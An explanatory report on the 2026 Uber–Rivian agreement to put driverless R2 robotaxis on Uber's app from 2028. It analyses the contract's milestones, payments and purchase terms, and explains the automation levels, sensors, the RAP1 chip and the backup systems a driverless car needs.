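# Rivian's self-driving technology and the R2 robotaxi planned for Uber in 2028

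## The March 2026 agreement and what a driverless R2 must do

On 19 March 2026 the ride-hailing company Uber and the electric-car maker Rivian announced a plan to put driverless versions of the Rivian R2, a midsize SUV, on Uber's app. Uber will invest up to $1.25 billion in Rivian through 2031, starting with $300 million once regulators approve the deal. Uber or its fleet partners will buy 10,000 of the robotaxis, and service is due to start in San Francisco and Miami in 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026). From 2030 the companies may negotiate the sale of up to 40,000 more. If Rivian reaches every milestone, thousands of R2s will drive unsupervised in 25 cities in the United States, Canada and Europe by the end of 2031, according to the announcement text in Coverager's *Uber to invest in Rivian*. Chapman's *Uber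 is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (2026) reports a total of 50,000 robotaxis, which includes the 40,000 still to be negotiated.

The 2028 date covers only a small part of this plan, a commercial start in two cities. That doesn't require 10,000 cars, and a few dozen might be enough for the companies to call the service launched. The hard part is building cars that can carry a passenger with nobody at the wheel.

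### Rivian and Uber

Rivian, based in Irvine, California, became known for its expensive R1T pickup and R1S SUV and for its electric delivery vans. The R2 is a smaller model for a wider market. Customer deliveries began in June 2026 and have already increased the company's total sales. Levin (2026) reported in *Rivian Just Had Its Best Quarter Ever. Thank The R2* that Rivian delivered 19,248 vehicles across all models in the third quarter, 45% more than a year before. Rivian expects to deliver 65,000 to 70,000 vehicles in 2026, up from about 42,000 in 2025.

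When Uber signed the deal, Rivian had not yet started making the R2, according to TechCrunch's *Uber taps Rivian to build robotaxis in deal worth up to $1.25B*. It had not tested or deployed a self-driving system designed for robotaxis, and the Georgia factory where it plans to build the robotaxis was still under construction. Rivian has since started making the R2, at least the version that people drive. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to investors about the deal, Rivian withdrew its forecast of positive adjusted EBITDA (roughly, operating profit before interest, tax and depreciation) in 2027 because it expected to spend more on autonomy research.

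Uber once tried to build self-driving cars itself, but after a fatal crash in 2018 it sold that unit and began offering other companies' robotaxis on its app. *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again* (Mathews, 2026) described the Rivian deal as a significant reversal, with terms that seem designed to limit Uber's risk. Uber now buys cars as well as listing them, but other companies still supply the self-driving technology. Electrek lists Waymo, Zoox, May Mobility, Momenta, Nuro and Lucid among Uber's other partners. The Lucid agreement alone covers up to 20,000 robotaxis, Smart Cities Dive reported, and Uber wants to carry the largest share of the world's autonomous ride-hailing trips by 2029.

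So Uber has other ways to reach its goal if Rivian is late. Rivian has fewer alternatives, because for a set period it may not sell cars with its driverless system to Uber's direct competitors. Quartz reported that Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, cited Rivian's control over the vehicle, the onboard computer and the software as a reason for confidence. That control should make the parts easier to fit together, but it also means Rivian has no outside developer of driving software to fall back on if its own software is late.

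Rivian's *Master Framework Agreement* (2026), the main contract, runs for ten years and divides the work between Rivian and Uber. Rivian supplies the car and the driving system, obtains the permits for that system and writes a safety plan for each deployment. Uber runs the ride-hailing service, obtains the permits for it and employs or contracts the people who monitor or operate the cars remotely.

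### One trip at three levels of automation

The Rivian–Uber contract defines an autonomous vehicle using SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the usual source of the "levels" in news about self-driving cars. SAE, an engineering association that writes voluntary standards, sets out a scale from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where a system can drive anywhere a typical human could. The contract requires Level 4 and expressly does not require Level 5.

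SAE International's levels depend on whether a person or the system does each part of driving. One part is steering, accelerating and braking. Another is watching for objects and events and responding to them. A third, which SAE International calls the fallback, is dealing with a breakdown or with conditions the system was not designed for.

Suppose a driverless R2 is traveling from an apartment in San Francisco to the airport, first on city streets and then on the freeway. On the freeway, a front brake develops a fault, and the car pulls to the left whenever it slows down.

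At Level 2, the car may steer and brake for the whole trip, and the driver may even be allowed to let go of the wheel, but the driver must watch the road throughout. A Level 2 system can recognize and respond to only some of the things that happen on a road, so it relies on the driver for the rest. If the car pulls left, for example, the driver must notice, correct the steering or switch the system off, and get the car somewhere safe. Rivian's point-to-point driving, which takes the car from one address to another under supervision, is Level 2. In October 2026, Rivian was still releasing it only to selected owners (Lambert, 2026, *Rivian limits point-to-point driving to invite-only testers under NDA*).

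With eyes-off driving, the person drives through the city, switches the system on at the freeway and may then read a book while the system watches the road. If it is a Level 3 system, though, the person is still the backup and must stay awake. When something goes wrong, the system gives an alert and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person is expected to take over. Some faults come with no alert, but SAE International still expects the person to react to an obvious one, such as the car pulling hard to one side.

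At Level 4 the person could be asleep on the back seat, so the system has to detect the pull, correct the steering and bring the car to a safe stop without the passenger's help. Depending on the fault and the road, the car might park on the freeway shoulder or stop where it is.

The label "eyes-off" can describe either of the last two cases. A freeway system that always stops safely by itself when the person ignores the alert is Level 4, even if someone has to drive the last mile to the terminal. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes the two cases by asking why the person might have to drive. The system still depends on a human if the answer is "to maintain safety", but not if it is only "to reach your destination".

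SAE International defines responsibility only in a technical sense. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for the whole trip. At Level 3, the system drives, but the person is responsible for taking over when needed, even if they improperly fall asleep. At Level 4, the system is responsible for both driving and fallback, so the companies that build and dispatch the car must make sure it can do both. Law and contracts determine who pays after a crash.

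### Operating domain, safety drivers and remote assistance

A Level 4 system has to drive itself only within its operating domain, meaning the roads, area, speeds, hours and weather it is designed for. The domain matters at least as much as the level. Driverless airport shuttles have run for decades, and they count as Level 4 because barriers keep everything else off their tracks. SAE International points out that a Level 3 system on open roads in bad weather faces a much harder task than these shuttles do.

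The same applies to the 2028 launch, where "Level 4 in San Francisco" could mean a few flat neighborhoods in dry daylight or the whole city at any hour, including the hills, the fog and the freeway to the airport. In Miami, the domain might or might not include summer downpours. A company short of time can shrink the domain and still launch on schedule, but a service that stops whenever it rains hard is worth much less to Uber.

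Before a car drives alone, companies usually test it with a safety driver, who watches the system and takes over when needed. This supervision does not make the car Level 2 under SAE International's definitions, because the level describes what the manufacturer designed the finished system to do. No set of tests can conclusively verify the level. A report that Rivian is testing a "Level 4" R2 would therefore show the company's aim but very little about its progress. Better signs of progress are whether anyone is at the wheel and how often that person has to act. The contract allows in-person operators in cars on Uber's network, so the first R2s to pick up Uber customers could well have one.

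In remote assistance, off-site staff help a driverless car that is stuck or can't determine how to proceed. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. In another, the assistant supplies a new path around unexpected road construction. In both cases the car is already in a safe state and does all the driving itself. If a person steers or brakes over a wireless link, SAE International calls it remote driving and doesn't count it as automation.

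SAE International classes a system as Level 3 if it depends on a remote person to take over when it fails, even if the driver's seat is empty. The contract's term "remote operator" is broader than SAE International's "remote assistant" because it includes people who monitor or operate the car while it moves. An empty driver's seat in 2028 would be strong evidence that the R2 is Level 4, but its classification would also depend on what the remote staff do.

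### Why good supervised driving is not enough

A supervised car that can make an entire trip without help can still need its driver to prevent rare crashes, which would add up quickly across a large fleet. Suppose, to use invented round numbers, that a driver has to step in to prevent a crash once every 10,000 miles. An owner who drives 1,000 miles a month would have to do this about once in ten months, and would reasonably think the car excellent. A fleet of 10,000 robotaxis that each cover 100 miles a day would get into the same situation 100 times a day, with nobody there to step in.

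Records of supervised driving are also hard to interpret. A careful driver often brakes before it is clear whether the car would have braked by itself. Some of these interventions are unnecessary and some prevent a crash, but a count of interventions doesn't distinguish between them.

A driverless R2 must also handle failures unrelated to how well its software drives. In a supervised car, the human is the backup for almost all of them, such as a dead camera, a crashed computer or a weak brake. Without a human, the car needs redundancy, meaning backup steering, braking, power, sensing or computing that takes over when the main system fails. SAE International describes a Level 4 car that loses its main electrical supply and uses a second one to reach a safe stop, and another that switches to a spare computing module for the same purpose. An R2 could therefore drive well under supervision and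 still be unfit to drive alone, and a software update can't add a second power supply to a car that was built without one.

A driver also does many small things besides driving, such as noticing a soft tire before setting off or talking to a police officer after a collision. In a driverless fleet, an organization has to do these things. Uber's (2025) safety guidelines for its self-driving partners have separate headings for in-vehicle operators, remote operators, incident management, and fleet operations and maintenance.

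Supervised driving is still useful to Rivian. RJ Scaringe, its chief executive, counts on a "data flywheel", in which cars on the road supply recordings that are used to improve the software, which then goes back into the cars. More supervised miles should therefore improve the software, but that leaves open how much better it has to get and how Rivian could show that it has.

### The work to finish by 2028

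Six jobs must be done after the contract is signed before a regular driverless service can begin. They overlap, but a delay in an early one tends to hold up the rest.

1. Satisfy the contract. After the first $300 million, Uber's money depends on four further milestones, some of which require proof of how well the system drives. In October 2026 Scaringe was "very confident" of reaching one worth $250 million by the end of the year, Sriram and Roy (2026), in *Rivian says it’s on track for $250 million Uber funding by year-end*, reported.
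2. Equip the R2 to drive itself, and build it in volume. The R2 needs Rivian's third-generation platform, a new set of sensors and a computer built on Rivian's own chips. Employees were to get cars with this equipment in late 2026 and customers in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Rivian: LiDAR R2 reaches customers in 2027, employees get it this year*. The robotaxi also needs redundancy and whatever fittings a taxi requires.
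3. Train the driving software, using recordings from customers' cars and simulation, until it can handle the streets of both launch cities.
4. Take the driver out. Rivian has to get from supervised driving to an empty driver's seat, with eyes-off driving for private owners as a likely step on the way.
5. Show that the car is safe without a driver. This takes a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use.
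6. Obtain permits in California and meet Florida's rules, then run the service with Uber every day, including charging, cleaning, repairs, remote assistance and the occasional stranded car.

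## What the contract makes Rivian prove before Uber pays and buys

Three agreements dated 18 March 2026 set the terms of the deal. Rivian included all three as exhibits to its *Form 8-K* (2026), the 19 March notice to investors. The Subscription Agreement covers Uber's investment. The Master Framework Agreement covers the partnership as a whole, including how many cars Uber must buy. The Vehicle Production Agreement covers the robotaxi's design and production.

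US securities rules let a company black out terms it treats as confidential and considers immaterial to investors. Rivian did this in hundreds of places, so the public can read how the deal works but not most of the numbers needed to judge how hard its conditions are to meet.

In a recital, or background statement, at the start of the Vehicle Production Agreement, Rivian "intends to develop" a system capable of Level 4 driving. Fortune (2026) took this as a sign that Rivian still had much work left. Lawyers often describe future products this way, so the wording alone is weak evidence, but Uber was agreeing to buy something that did not exist.

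### The five investment milestones

Rivian's *Subscription Agreement* (2026) divides Uber's investment into five payments, each tied to an investment milestone. The first is $300 million, and the other four total $950 million. Rivian told investors that some of those four require "proven autonomy quality".

Rivian has not published what "proven autonomy quality" means. It left out the exhibit that defines the milestones and sets the deadlines, and it blacked out the size of each later payment. The phrase might refer to the number of miles between interventions, a crash rate compared with that of human drivers, or something else. How hard the requirement is to meet also depends on the threshold and on where Rivian has to do the driving.

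The first milestone doesn't seem to involve any test of the technology. Rivian doesn't have to certify that it has met this one, and the main condition the companies announced was regulatory approval.

A few clues about the later milestones remain in the public text:

- The Vehicle Production Agreement refers to "Production-Intent AVs" and points to the missing exhibit for the definition. These are presumably cars built close to the final design, so at least one milestone probably involves them.
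- Once Rivian has met the fourth milestone, it must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the cars it sells Uber can meet the vehicle rules of the markets they are meant for. This suggests that the companies expect wider expansion only at that stage.
- The companies tie their 25-city target for 2031 to meeting every milestone, so the last one is probably about scale, well after the 2028 launch.

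In its first-quarter results, Rivian (2026) disclosed one of the missing sums, $250 million that it expects by the end of 2026. If that is the entire second payment, $700 million remains for the last three.

Rivian expects this $250 million at least a year before any driverless service begins, so the milestone for it can't require such a service. Payment would show only that Rivian had passed some earlier test, possibly with a person still at the wheel.

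### How Rivian claims a payment

Suppose Rivian decides on 10 December 2026 that it has met the second milestone. It sends a written notice to SMB Holding Corporation, the Uber affiliate making the investment, certifying that it met the milestone and when. The affiliate then has a set period to check the claim, though Rivian has withheld the length of that period. If the affiliate is reasonably satisfied, it sends a confirmation, and the payment follows five business days later, provided the other conditions are met.

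Those conditions include any antitrust clearance the payment needs and, if stock exchange rules require it, a vote by Rivian's shareholders. Rivian must also not be in continuing breach of certain promises, including that it is solvent.

No independent body has to check the result. Rivian must give Uber's affiliate the information and access it reasonably asks for, but may hold back highly confidential or competitively sensitive material. For a self-driving company, that could include some of the most useful evidence. If they disagree, they negotiate for 30 days and then go to private arbitration in San Francisco, so outsiders might never learn that Uber disputed a result.

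Uber has some reason to be strict, since it is paying and will later put its customers in these cars, but it also has reasons to be flexible, because it wants a supply of robotaxis and will own Rivian shares. The two companies can agree to move a deadline, and either can waive a condition in writing. A payment would therefore be good evidence that Uber was satisfied with Rivian's progress, but weaker evidence that Rivian had passed the original test by the original deadline.

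### How many shares Uber gets

Uber receives newly issued Rivian shares for its money. The first payment of $300 million buys shares at Rivian's average price over the 30 trading days ending on 17 March 2026, weighted by trading volume. That average was about $15.35, so Uber gets about 19.55 million shares.

For each later payment, the 30-day average ends the day before Rivian meets the milestone. The cash amount is fixed, so the number of shares depends on the price. $950 million would buy 95 million shares at $10 each, about 63 million at $15, and about 32 million at $30.

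Rivian has roughly 1.46 billion shares, judging by the market value and $13.54 share price that 雷 (2026) reported in November in *电动汽车Rivian第三季营收22亿美元*. The new shares would add about 6.5% to that total if priced at $10, but only about 2.2% if priced at $30. So if the share price is low when Rivian meets a milestone, existing shareholders give up more of the company for the same cash.

Rivian's share price can change sharply in a short time. In July 2026, Rivian's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) offered new shares to the public at $15.50, although the last sale on 6 July had been at $20.14. Averaging the price over 30 days reduces the effect of such changes but doesn't remove it.

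For the later payments, Uber's affiliate may choose pre-funded warrants instead of shares. It would pay almost the full price upfront and could turn the warrants into shares later for a tenth of a cent each. It couldn't convert them if that would take its holding above a set limit, which can be no higher than 19.99%.

### What Uber has paid so far

Uber has almost certainly made the first payment. At the end of April, Rivian expected to receive the $300 million in the second quarter. By 30 July, when Electrek reported the second-quarter results, Rivian listed only the $250 million as still to come from Uber.

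Rivian's cash figures also suggest that Uber paid. Electrek's table shows Rivian's cash and short-term investments rising from $4.83 billion to $5.31 billion during the second quarter, even though the business used up $849 million. About $1.33 billion must therefore have come from elsewhere. Volkswagen, which has its own investment deal with Rivian, paid $1 billion on 30 April. That leaves about $330 million, close to the sum Uber owed. Other items could account for part of it, but the match is probably not a coincidence.

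Uber's second payment, of $250 million, had not arrived by the end of September. Rivian started the third quarter with $5.31 billion, raised about $1.3 billion from its July share sale and used $1.12 billion, which left about $5.5 billion. 雷 reported the same total, which would have been $250 million higher if Uber had paid. In early November, *Rivian : 250 M$ d’Uber attendus et un R2 qui décolle* (Tessier, 2026) still described the money as expected by the end of the year.

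Neither company may announce a milestone without the other's consent unless the law or stock exchange rules require it, so Rivian could meet one without the public learning of it right away. But the new shares would have to appear in Rivian's accounts. When Volkswagen paid its $1 billion, Rivian reported that it had issued 62,889,522 shares at $15.90 each. A similar notice naming Uber would be the clearest public sign of a second payment, though it probably wouldn't describe the test.

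### What Uber has to buy

Uber's obligation to buy cars is separate from its obligation to invest. Uber's agreement with Rivian sets out three rounds of purchases, each with its own conditions.

The first round consists of ordinary R2s whose hardware and driving system are capable of Level 4, so that the companies can convert them into robotaxis later. Once Rivian has met a condition, Uber will buy up to a set number of these cars by a set date, but Rivian has withheld the condition, the number and the date. Because the number is a maximum, Uber's minimum purchase in this round is also unclear.

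This round may matter most for 2028, since converted R2s could be enough for a small launch. The factory-installed hardware would then have to be good enough for driverless use, because replacing major parts in finished cars would be slow and expensive.

The second round is the 10,000 robotaxis in the headlines. These come with the Level 4 system and fittings for use in a ride-hailing fleet. Uber must buy them after Rivian meets another withheld condition, over a period that is also withheld. If Uber buys more than required in one period, it can buy fewer later.

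The third round is for at least 40,000 more vehicles, but only if Uber and Rivian agree on a price. They have until one year after Rivian meets a milestone that includes proven autonomy quality. If they miss that deadline, a clause called "Phase 2 Nullification Event" takes effect, and all four of its consequences are blacked out.

In the press release, the companies called this last round an "option to negotiate" and gave the 40,000 as a maximum, whereas the contract makes it a minimum. The press release is the better guide to what Uber owes today, because the minimum only applies if the companies agree on a price, and either can prevent the third round by not agreeing.

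The often-quoted total of 50,000 cars leaves out the first round altogether, since the contract counts the 50,000 as additional to those R2s.

Seven exceptions limit Uber's duty to buy, and Rivian blacked out all of them. The companies check them again for each ordering period, so Uber could have to buy in one period but not in the next. The public text doesn't settle whether any exception covers cars that fail a safety standard, which would be unsurprising, or weak passenger demand. A demand exception would be much worse for Rivian, because it could build a working robotaxi and still lose the orders.

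The contract is more lenient about delays on Rivian's side. If regulators, factory trouble or an unexpected safety problem within Rivian's area of responsibility keeps Uber from buying on schedule, the companies must discuss an extension or a new schedule in good faith, but they don't have to agree on one.

Rivian may stop making the ordinary R2 and then, after giving Uber notice, stop making the robotaxi too. If Uber asks, Rivian must negotiate in good faith to keep the robotaxi in production until the partnership ends.

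### Who does what

The division of work is easier to see than the purchase conditions, although some of it is also withheld.

| Job | Rivian | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Designs, tests and updates it | Gives feedback and may request features |
| Car | Builds it and, with its suppliers, provides the factory tools | Buys it, directly or through fleet partners |
| Permits | Obtains those for the driving system and for selling the car | Obtains those for the ride service and keeps the cars it runs within the rules |
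| Safety documents | Writes a safety plan for each deployment, and a safety case | Shares some duties that Rivian has withheld |
| Passengers | Has no say over fares | Runs the app and sets fares |
| Operators inside the car | May employ them | May employ them |
| Remote operators | Does not employ them under the contract's definition | Employs or contracts them |
| Defects and recalls | Reports defects and arranges repairs | Supplies information from the fleet |
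| Duties that change hands | Performs them at first | Takes them over later |

Remote operation could be awkward under this arrangement because Rivian's software has to detect when it needs help and Uber's staff have to provide it. The two companies will need to agree on what the staff can see and what they may tell the car to do, and then test the whole process together. A company that both builds the system and employs the remote staff can settle these questions internally.

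Rivian is also responsible at first for some duties that later pass to Uber. The duties and transfer dates are blacked out, but the surrounding clauses deal with fleet operations, so the duties probably include some of the daily work of keeping robotaxis on the road. If so, Rivian may need its own people or contractors in the first cities before the service opens.

The Vehicle Production Agreement puts most of the risk of overlooked work on Rivian. Rivian is responsible for any task needed to make the driving system work in the R2, even if nobody listed it. Rivian and its suppliers also have to buy or build the factory tools, and Uber owes nothing toward them. The later milestone payments come only after Rivian has met the tests, so Rivian has to pay for the work first.

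The companies must also negotiate a separate deployment plan for each launch. The plan sets the area, the performance each company must reach, the safety standards and what happens after an incident. It can also include a check of which trip requests the cars can serve. San Francisco and Miami each need a plan, and agreeing on both could take much of the time before 2028. Even a car that had met an investment milestone would have to satisfy the local plan before carrying Uber's passengers.

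The public text of the Master Framework Agreement sets no launch date. The companies gave 2028 as an expected date in their press release. Rivian could face consequences for missing a milestone deadline or breaking a promise in a future deployment plan, but the public text shows no penalty for launching in 2029.

### The software fee and exclusivity

Uber pays for the cars, and it or its fleet partners also pay a "recurring automated driver" (RAD) fee for the Level 4 software and related updates and services. The fee applies to cars from the first two rounds for as long as those cars last. Rivian withheld the amount and how it is calculated, so the fee could depend on miles, months, trips or something else.

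With a fee per mile, Rivian would earn little from a car while it was parked because of heavy rain or waiting for a repair. A flat monthly fee would leave more of that risk with Uber. In either case, a larger fleet would bring Rivian steady income after the sale, which ordinary car sales mostly don't.

In return, Rivian accepted several limits besides the ban on selling driverless cars to Uber's direct competitors. Uber has the first right to launch Rivian's robotaxis in any new city before Rivian can do so with a competitor. Where the two companies launch together, Uber gets a period of early access. For a certain number of robotaxis, Uber also has a "most favored nation" term on price, which normally means no other customer may get a better deal.

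Rivian has withheld the length of the exclusivity period and six exceptions to the rules. Most of the definition of a direct competitor is also blacked out. Nothing in the public wording stops Rivian from selling cars with eyes-off driving to private owners. The agreements also mention a possible ride service run by Rivian itself, but the conditions for it are blacked out.

### How the partnership can end

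The Master Framework Agreement lasts ten years, and the companies can extend it one year at a time if both agree. Either may leave early if the other commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it within 90 days. Insolvency is also a ground for ending the agreement, as is a takeover of one company by a direct competitor of the other. Six more clauses on ending the agreement are blacked out, and some of them probably cover grounds already named in the main filing.

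If the partnership's Master Framework Agreement ends, either side may also cancel the Subscription Agreement, and with it any remaining investment payments. The Subscription Agreement has another termination clause, which Rivian withheld completely. It might deal with missed milestone deadlines, a natural reason to stop paying, but that is a guess.

Cars that Uber had already bought could stay in service after the partnership ends, and parts of the contract, including the fee schedule, continue to apply to them. The cars would still need working software and valid permits, so they might not stay on the road for long if Rivian went bankrupt.

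### What the plan costs Rivian

Rivian withdrew its forecast of positive adjusted EBITDA for 2027 without giving a new date for reaching that target or a figure for the extra autonomy spending.

In November 2026, Rivian forecast an adjusted EBITDA loss of $1.75 billion to $1.85 billion for the year. Its free cash flow for the first nine months was minus $3.05 billion, which includes spending on factories and everything else Rivian does. At that rate, the $250 million expected from Uber would last about three weeks, and the full $1.25 billion less than four months.

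Rivian must spend Uber's investment on Level 4 hardware and software and on fitting them into its cars. This gives Uber limited protection, because Rivian was going to spend heavily on autonomy anyway and can now use that money elsewhere.

Missing the $250 million milestone by a few months would probably not leave Rivian short of money, because it has other sources of cash. It ended September with about $6.1 billion available, including a credit line, and expected another $1 billion from a Volkswagen loan in October. In July, Quartz (2026) reported a total of more than $14 billion, but that included a government loan for the Georgia factory and investments from Volkswagen and Uber that Rivian had not yet received. A delay would be more serious if it happened because the software still couldn't pass Uber's test.

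## Equipping the R2 to drive itself and building it in volume

The R2s that customers have received since June 2026 cannot be turned into robotaxis by a software update. They lack the third-generation platform, and Rivian has no plans to fit lidar to cars already on the road, as Castillo reported in *Rivian LiDAR and RAP1* (2026). Rivian will therefore have to build Uber's cars after it introduces the new hardware.

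Rivian described the sensors and computer in detail at an event in December 2025, but it has said very little about backup systems for steering, braking and power, which a driverless car needs just as much.

### What each sensor sees and misses

The platform has 11 cameras, five radars and one lidar. The fullest account of them is Coconote's *Rivian Autonomy & AI Roadmap*, a machine transcript of the December event. The event was a sales pitch by Rivian, so the transcript is more reliable about which sensors the platform has than about how well they work.

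The cameras supply most of the data. They total 65 megapixels, 10 more than in Rivian's R1 models, and pick up color and fine detail, such as lane paint, brake lights and a police officer's raised hand. But a camera image is flat, so the software has to estimate distances from it. Vidya Rajagopalan, who leads Rivian's electrical hardware team, said cameras also perform poorly in low light, excessive light and fog.

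Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes, which gives an object's distance and speed directly, even in darkness. One radar faces forward and the other four are at the corners. The corner radars can switch to a short-range mode with enough detail that Rivian removed the ultrasonic parking sensors. Radar images are still coarse, so the echo from a pedestrian standing next to a parked van may blend into the van's much stronger echo.

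The long-range lidar faces forward. It measures distance with its own laser light, so it works at night and gives a much sharper three-dimensional picture than radar. Rajagopalan said a modern automotive lidar records around five million points a second, about 25 times as many as ten years ago. Rain, fog and spray scatter the laser pulses, a weakness Rivian did not mention in its presentation.

| Situation | Cameras | Radars | Lidar |
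|---|---|---|---|
| Low sun straight ahead | May lose much of the scene | Work normally | Mostly works |
| Unlit street | Weak beyond the headlights | Work normally | Works well |
| Heavy rain | Blurred lenses, low contrast | Work, with some loss | Shorter range, false points |
| Thick fog | Poor | Work | Much shorter range |
| Color of a traffic light | Visible | Not visible | Not visible |

Suppose a robotaxi is driving west in San Francisco at sunset, and the sun is right behind a traffic light. The radars and the lidar can detect the cars crossing ahead, but not whether the light is red. The car would need another camera with a usable view, or it would have to slow down and treat the light as unknown.

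Heavy rain in Miami weakens both the cameras and the lidar, leaving radar as the only sensor near full strength, so the lidar will probably help more on dark streets than in storms. James Philbin, Rivian's head of autonomy, has said that cameras alone can't handle conditions such as fog and snow, but radar will probably help more than lidar there too.

### The RAP1 chip and its computer

Rivian designed the RAP1 chip to replace Nvidia's technology in its cars, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. (TSMC) produces it, according to Bloomberg's *Rivian Tumbles After Unveiling AI Chip for Self-Driving Push* (2025). TSMC uses a 5-nanometer process, which is the name of a manufacturing generation, not a measurement of any part of the chip. Later generations usually fit more circuits into the same area and use less power per calculation.

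The headline specification is 1,600 sparse INT8 TOPS:

- TOPS means trillions of operations per second, where an operation is a single multiplication or addition.
- INT8 means that the chip does this arithmetic on 8-bit integers, which can take only 256 different values. They are less precise than the numbers people normally use to train neural networks, but quicker to process and usually good enough for running a finished network.
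- "Sparse" means that the count assumes many of the network's numbers are zero, so the chip can skip them. Chipmakers commonly assume that half are zero, which doubles the advertised rate.

If Rivian follows that convention, the computer would reach about 800 TOPS on a network with no zeros to skip, but Rivian hasn't published that figure.

The car's computer is rated at 1,600 TOPS, or 800 for each of its two RAP1 chips. Rajagopalan gave the per-chip figure and said that the computer contains two. Flaherty reported the same numbers in *Rivian develops its own silicon for self-driving*, and Rivian's own page about the event lists 1,600 for the computer. However, The Next Web's *Uber and Rivian strike $1.25bn robotaxi deal* and Castillo both give 1,600 for a single chip, and Electrek's *Rivian AI & Autonomy Day* quotes even Scaringe describing a 1,600-TOPS chip.

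Rajagopalan said the computer has four times the peak performance of Rivian's previous one and is two and a half times as power-efficient. These figures imply that it draws about 60% more power at full load. Rivian cools it with liquid in the R2.

The two chips exchange data over a connection called RivLink at up to 128 gigabits a second. That is more than five times the about 23 gigabits a second that all 11 cameras together would produce before compression, assuming 30 frames a second and 12 bits per pixel.

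Rivian says the computer can process 5 billion pixels a second. The cameras have a combined resolution of 65 megapixels, so at 30 frames a second they would produce 1.95 billion pixels a second, or 39% of that capacity. At 60 frames a second they would use 78%. The lidar's five million points a second would add little to this load.

A larger neural network would reduce this spare capacity because it does more calculations for every pixel, so the computer could run short of processing power well before reaching 5 billion pixels. Rajagopalan didn't say which network Rivian used to measure that rate. Rivian designed the chip with room for future models, but nobody yet knows how large a network unsupervised driving in San Francisco will require. If it needs more processing power than two RAP1s can provide, Rivian could link more of them, but that would require a new computer and another round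 of testing.

Designing its own chip let Rivian start writing software for it almost a year earlier than it could have with a supplier's chip, Rajagopalan said. Scaringe said it also saves hundreds of dollars per vehicle, according to CleanTechnica's *Rivian Has A Different Take On Autonomous Cars* (2025). But Rivian has to find the faults in RAP1 on its own. Nvidia's chips go into many companies' cars, and any of those companies might find a problem before Rivian does.

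### Backups for a car with no driver

When a car detects a fault, it can switch off the affected system or keep it working on a backup. Switching it off is often acceptable when a driver can take over, but a robotaxi has to keep the system working at least until it has stopped safely.

Most of what Rivian has disclosed about its RAP1 chip concerns detecting errors. Some circuits do the same calculation twice and compare the results, the memory can correct certain errors, and the chip tests itself when the car starts and at intervals afterward. Rivian designed each part of the chip to a level of ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of electronics in cars. These measures make an undetected error less likely, but they don't show that the car could keep driving after a chip failed.

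**Computing.** The two chips could back each other up. If each handles half of the 5 billion pixels, one alone could process 2.5 billion, more than the 1.95 billion in the example above. But the working chip would also need the camera data, and pictures from any camera connected only to the failed chip would be lost, however fast RivLink is. The chips also share a circuit board, so a coolant leak or a failed power feed could disable both. Rivian hasn't said whether the robotaxi will have a separate second computer, or whether one RAP1 can bring the car to a stop.

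**Steering.** If the power assistance fails in an ordinary car, the driver can still turn the wheel with more effort. A robotaxi has no driver to do this, so it needs a second way to steer by electric motor, with its own electronics and power feed.

**Braking.** If a car loses brake assistance, a driver can press the pedal harder. A driverless car needs a second electronic unit that can apply the brakes while keeping the car straight. An electric car's motors can also slow it, but they are a poor backup on their own because they depend on the main battery and on the tires they drive.

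These backups would all fail together if they shared one power supply. The car therefore needs two low-voltage supplies, separate enough that a short circuit in one doesn't disable the other. Each has to be able to run the computer, some of the sensors, the steering and the brakes until the car has stopped.

A robotaxi must still be able to detect its surroundings in every direction that matters if a sensor fails. The R2's cameras and radars partly back each other up, and the lidar adds a third kind of sensor in front. Dirt is a more common problem than a broken part, and one splash of mud could cover several sensors, so the car also needs a way to clean them or detect when they're blocked.

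Rivian has published no specifications for backup steering, braking or power in the R2 robotaxi. Rivian and Uber may well have agreed on them in the Vehicle Production Agreement, much of which is blacked out. Motor1's *Uber, Rivian, And The $1.25 Billion Robotaxi Deal* predicts redundant steering and braking, extra cameras and radar, and more computing power than in customers' cars. That is a sensible guess, but it probably didn't come from a Rivian specification, because Motor1 called lidar only "likely" months after Rivian had announced it.

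Waymo, which already runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has been more open. Its safety reports describe a second computer that can bring the car to a safe stop, along with backup steering, braking and power. Lucid has advertised a fully redundant electrical system in the Gravity, the SUV it is supplying for Uber's service with Nuro.

Rivian may already have the brakes and steering it needs, even though it hasn't described them publicly. Carmakers usually choose and test these parts years before production, so Rivian should have settled on them by now if it wants robotaxis in 2028. A published description of how the R2 stops after losing its main power supply would be better evidence of progress than another computing speed figure.

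### One lidar or several

Rivian's sensor set is modest for a robotaxi.

| Vehicle | Cameras | Radars | Lidars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian R2, third-generation platform | 11 | 5 | 1, facing forward |
| Waymo, sixth-generation system | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Waymo, older Jaguar I-Pace | 29 | 6 | 5 |
| Lucid Gravity with Nuro's system | Several | Several | Several, covering all sides |

Waymo published the sensor counts for its sixth-generation system in August 2024 and said that better sensors let it use fewer than on the Jaguar. It also fits microphones to pick up sirens. The car that Lucid, Nuro and Uber showed in January 2026 has sensors around the body and in a low unit on the roof.

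The number of sensors is at best a rough way to compare the two systems, since one good camera can replace two poor ones. The bigger difference is that Waymo's lidars cover the whole area around the car, while Rivian's covers only the front.

There are decent reasons for the R2's only lidar to face forward. At speed, most things a car might hit are ahead of it, and early detection matters most there because stopping takes so long. Cameras and corner radars cover the sides and rear, where distances are usually shorter. A single small lidar is also easier to build into a family car, and Rajagopalan emphasized that the R2 has no "taxi cab style bump". If these cars sell in large numbers, Rivian will get far more lidar recordings than it could from a few hundred test vehicles with sensors on the roof.

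Some people would say even one lidar sensor is unnecessary. Tesla relies on cameras, and Electrek noted that the Chinese carmaker XPeng has recently moved toward the same approach. Philbin conceded at the event that cameras alone can handle most driving tasks most of the time, but argued that full autonomy has to work all of the time.

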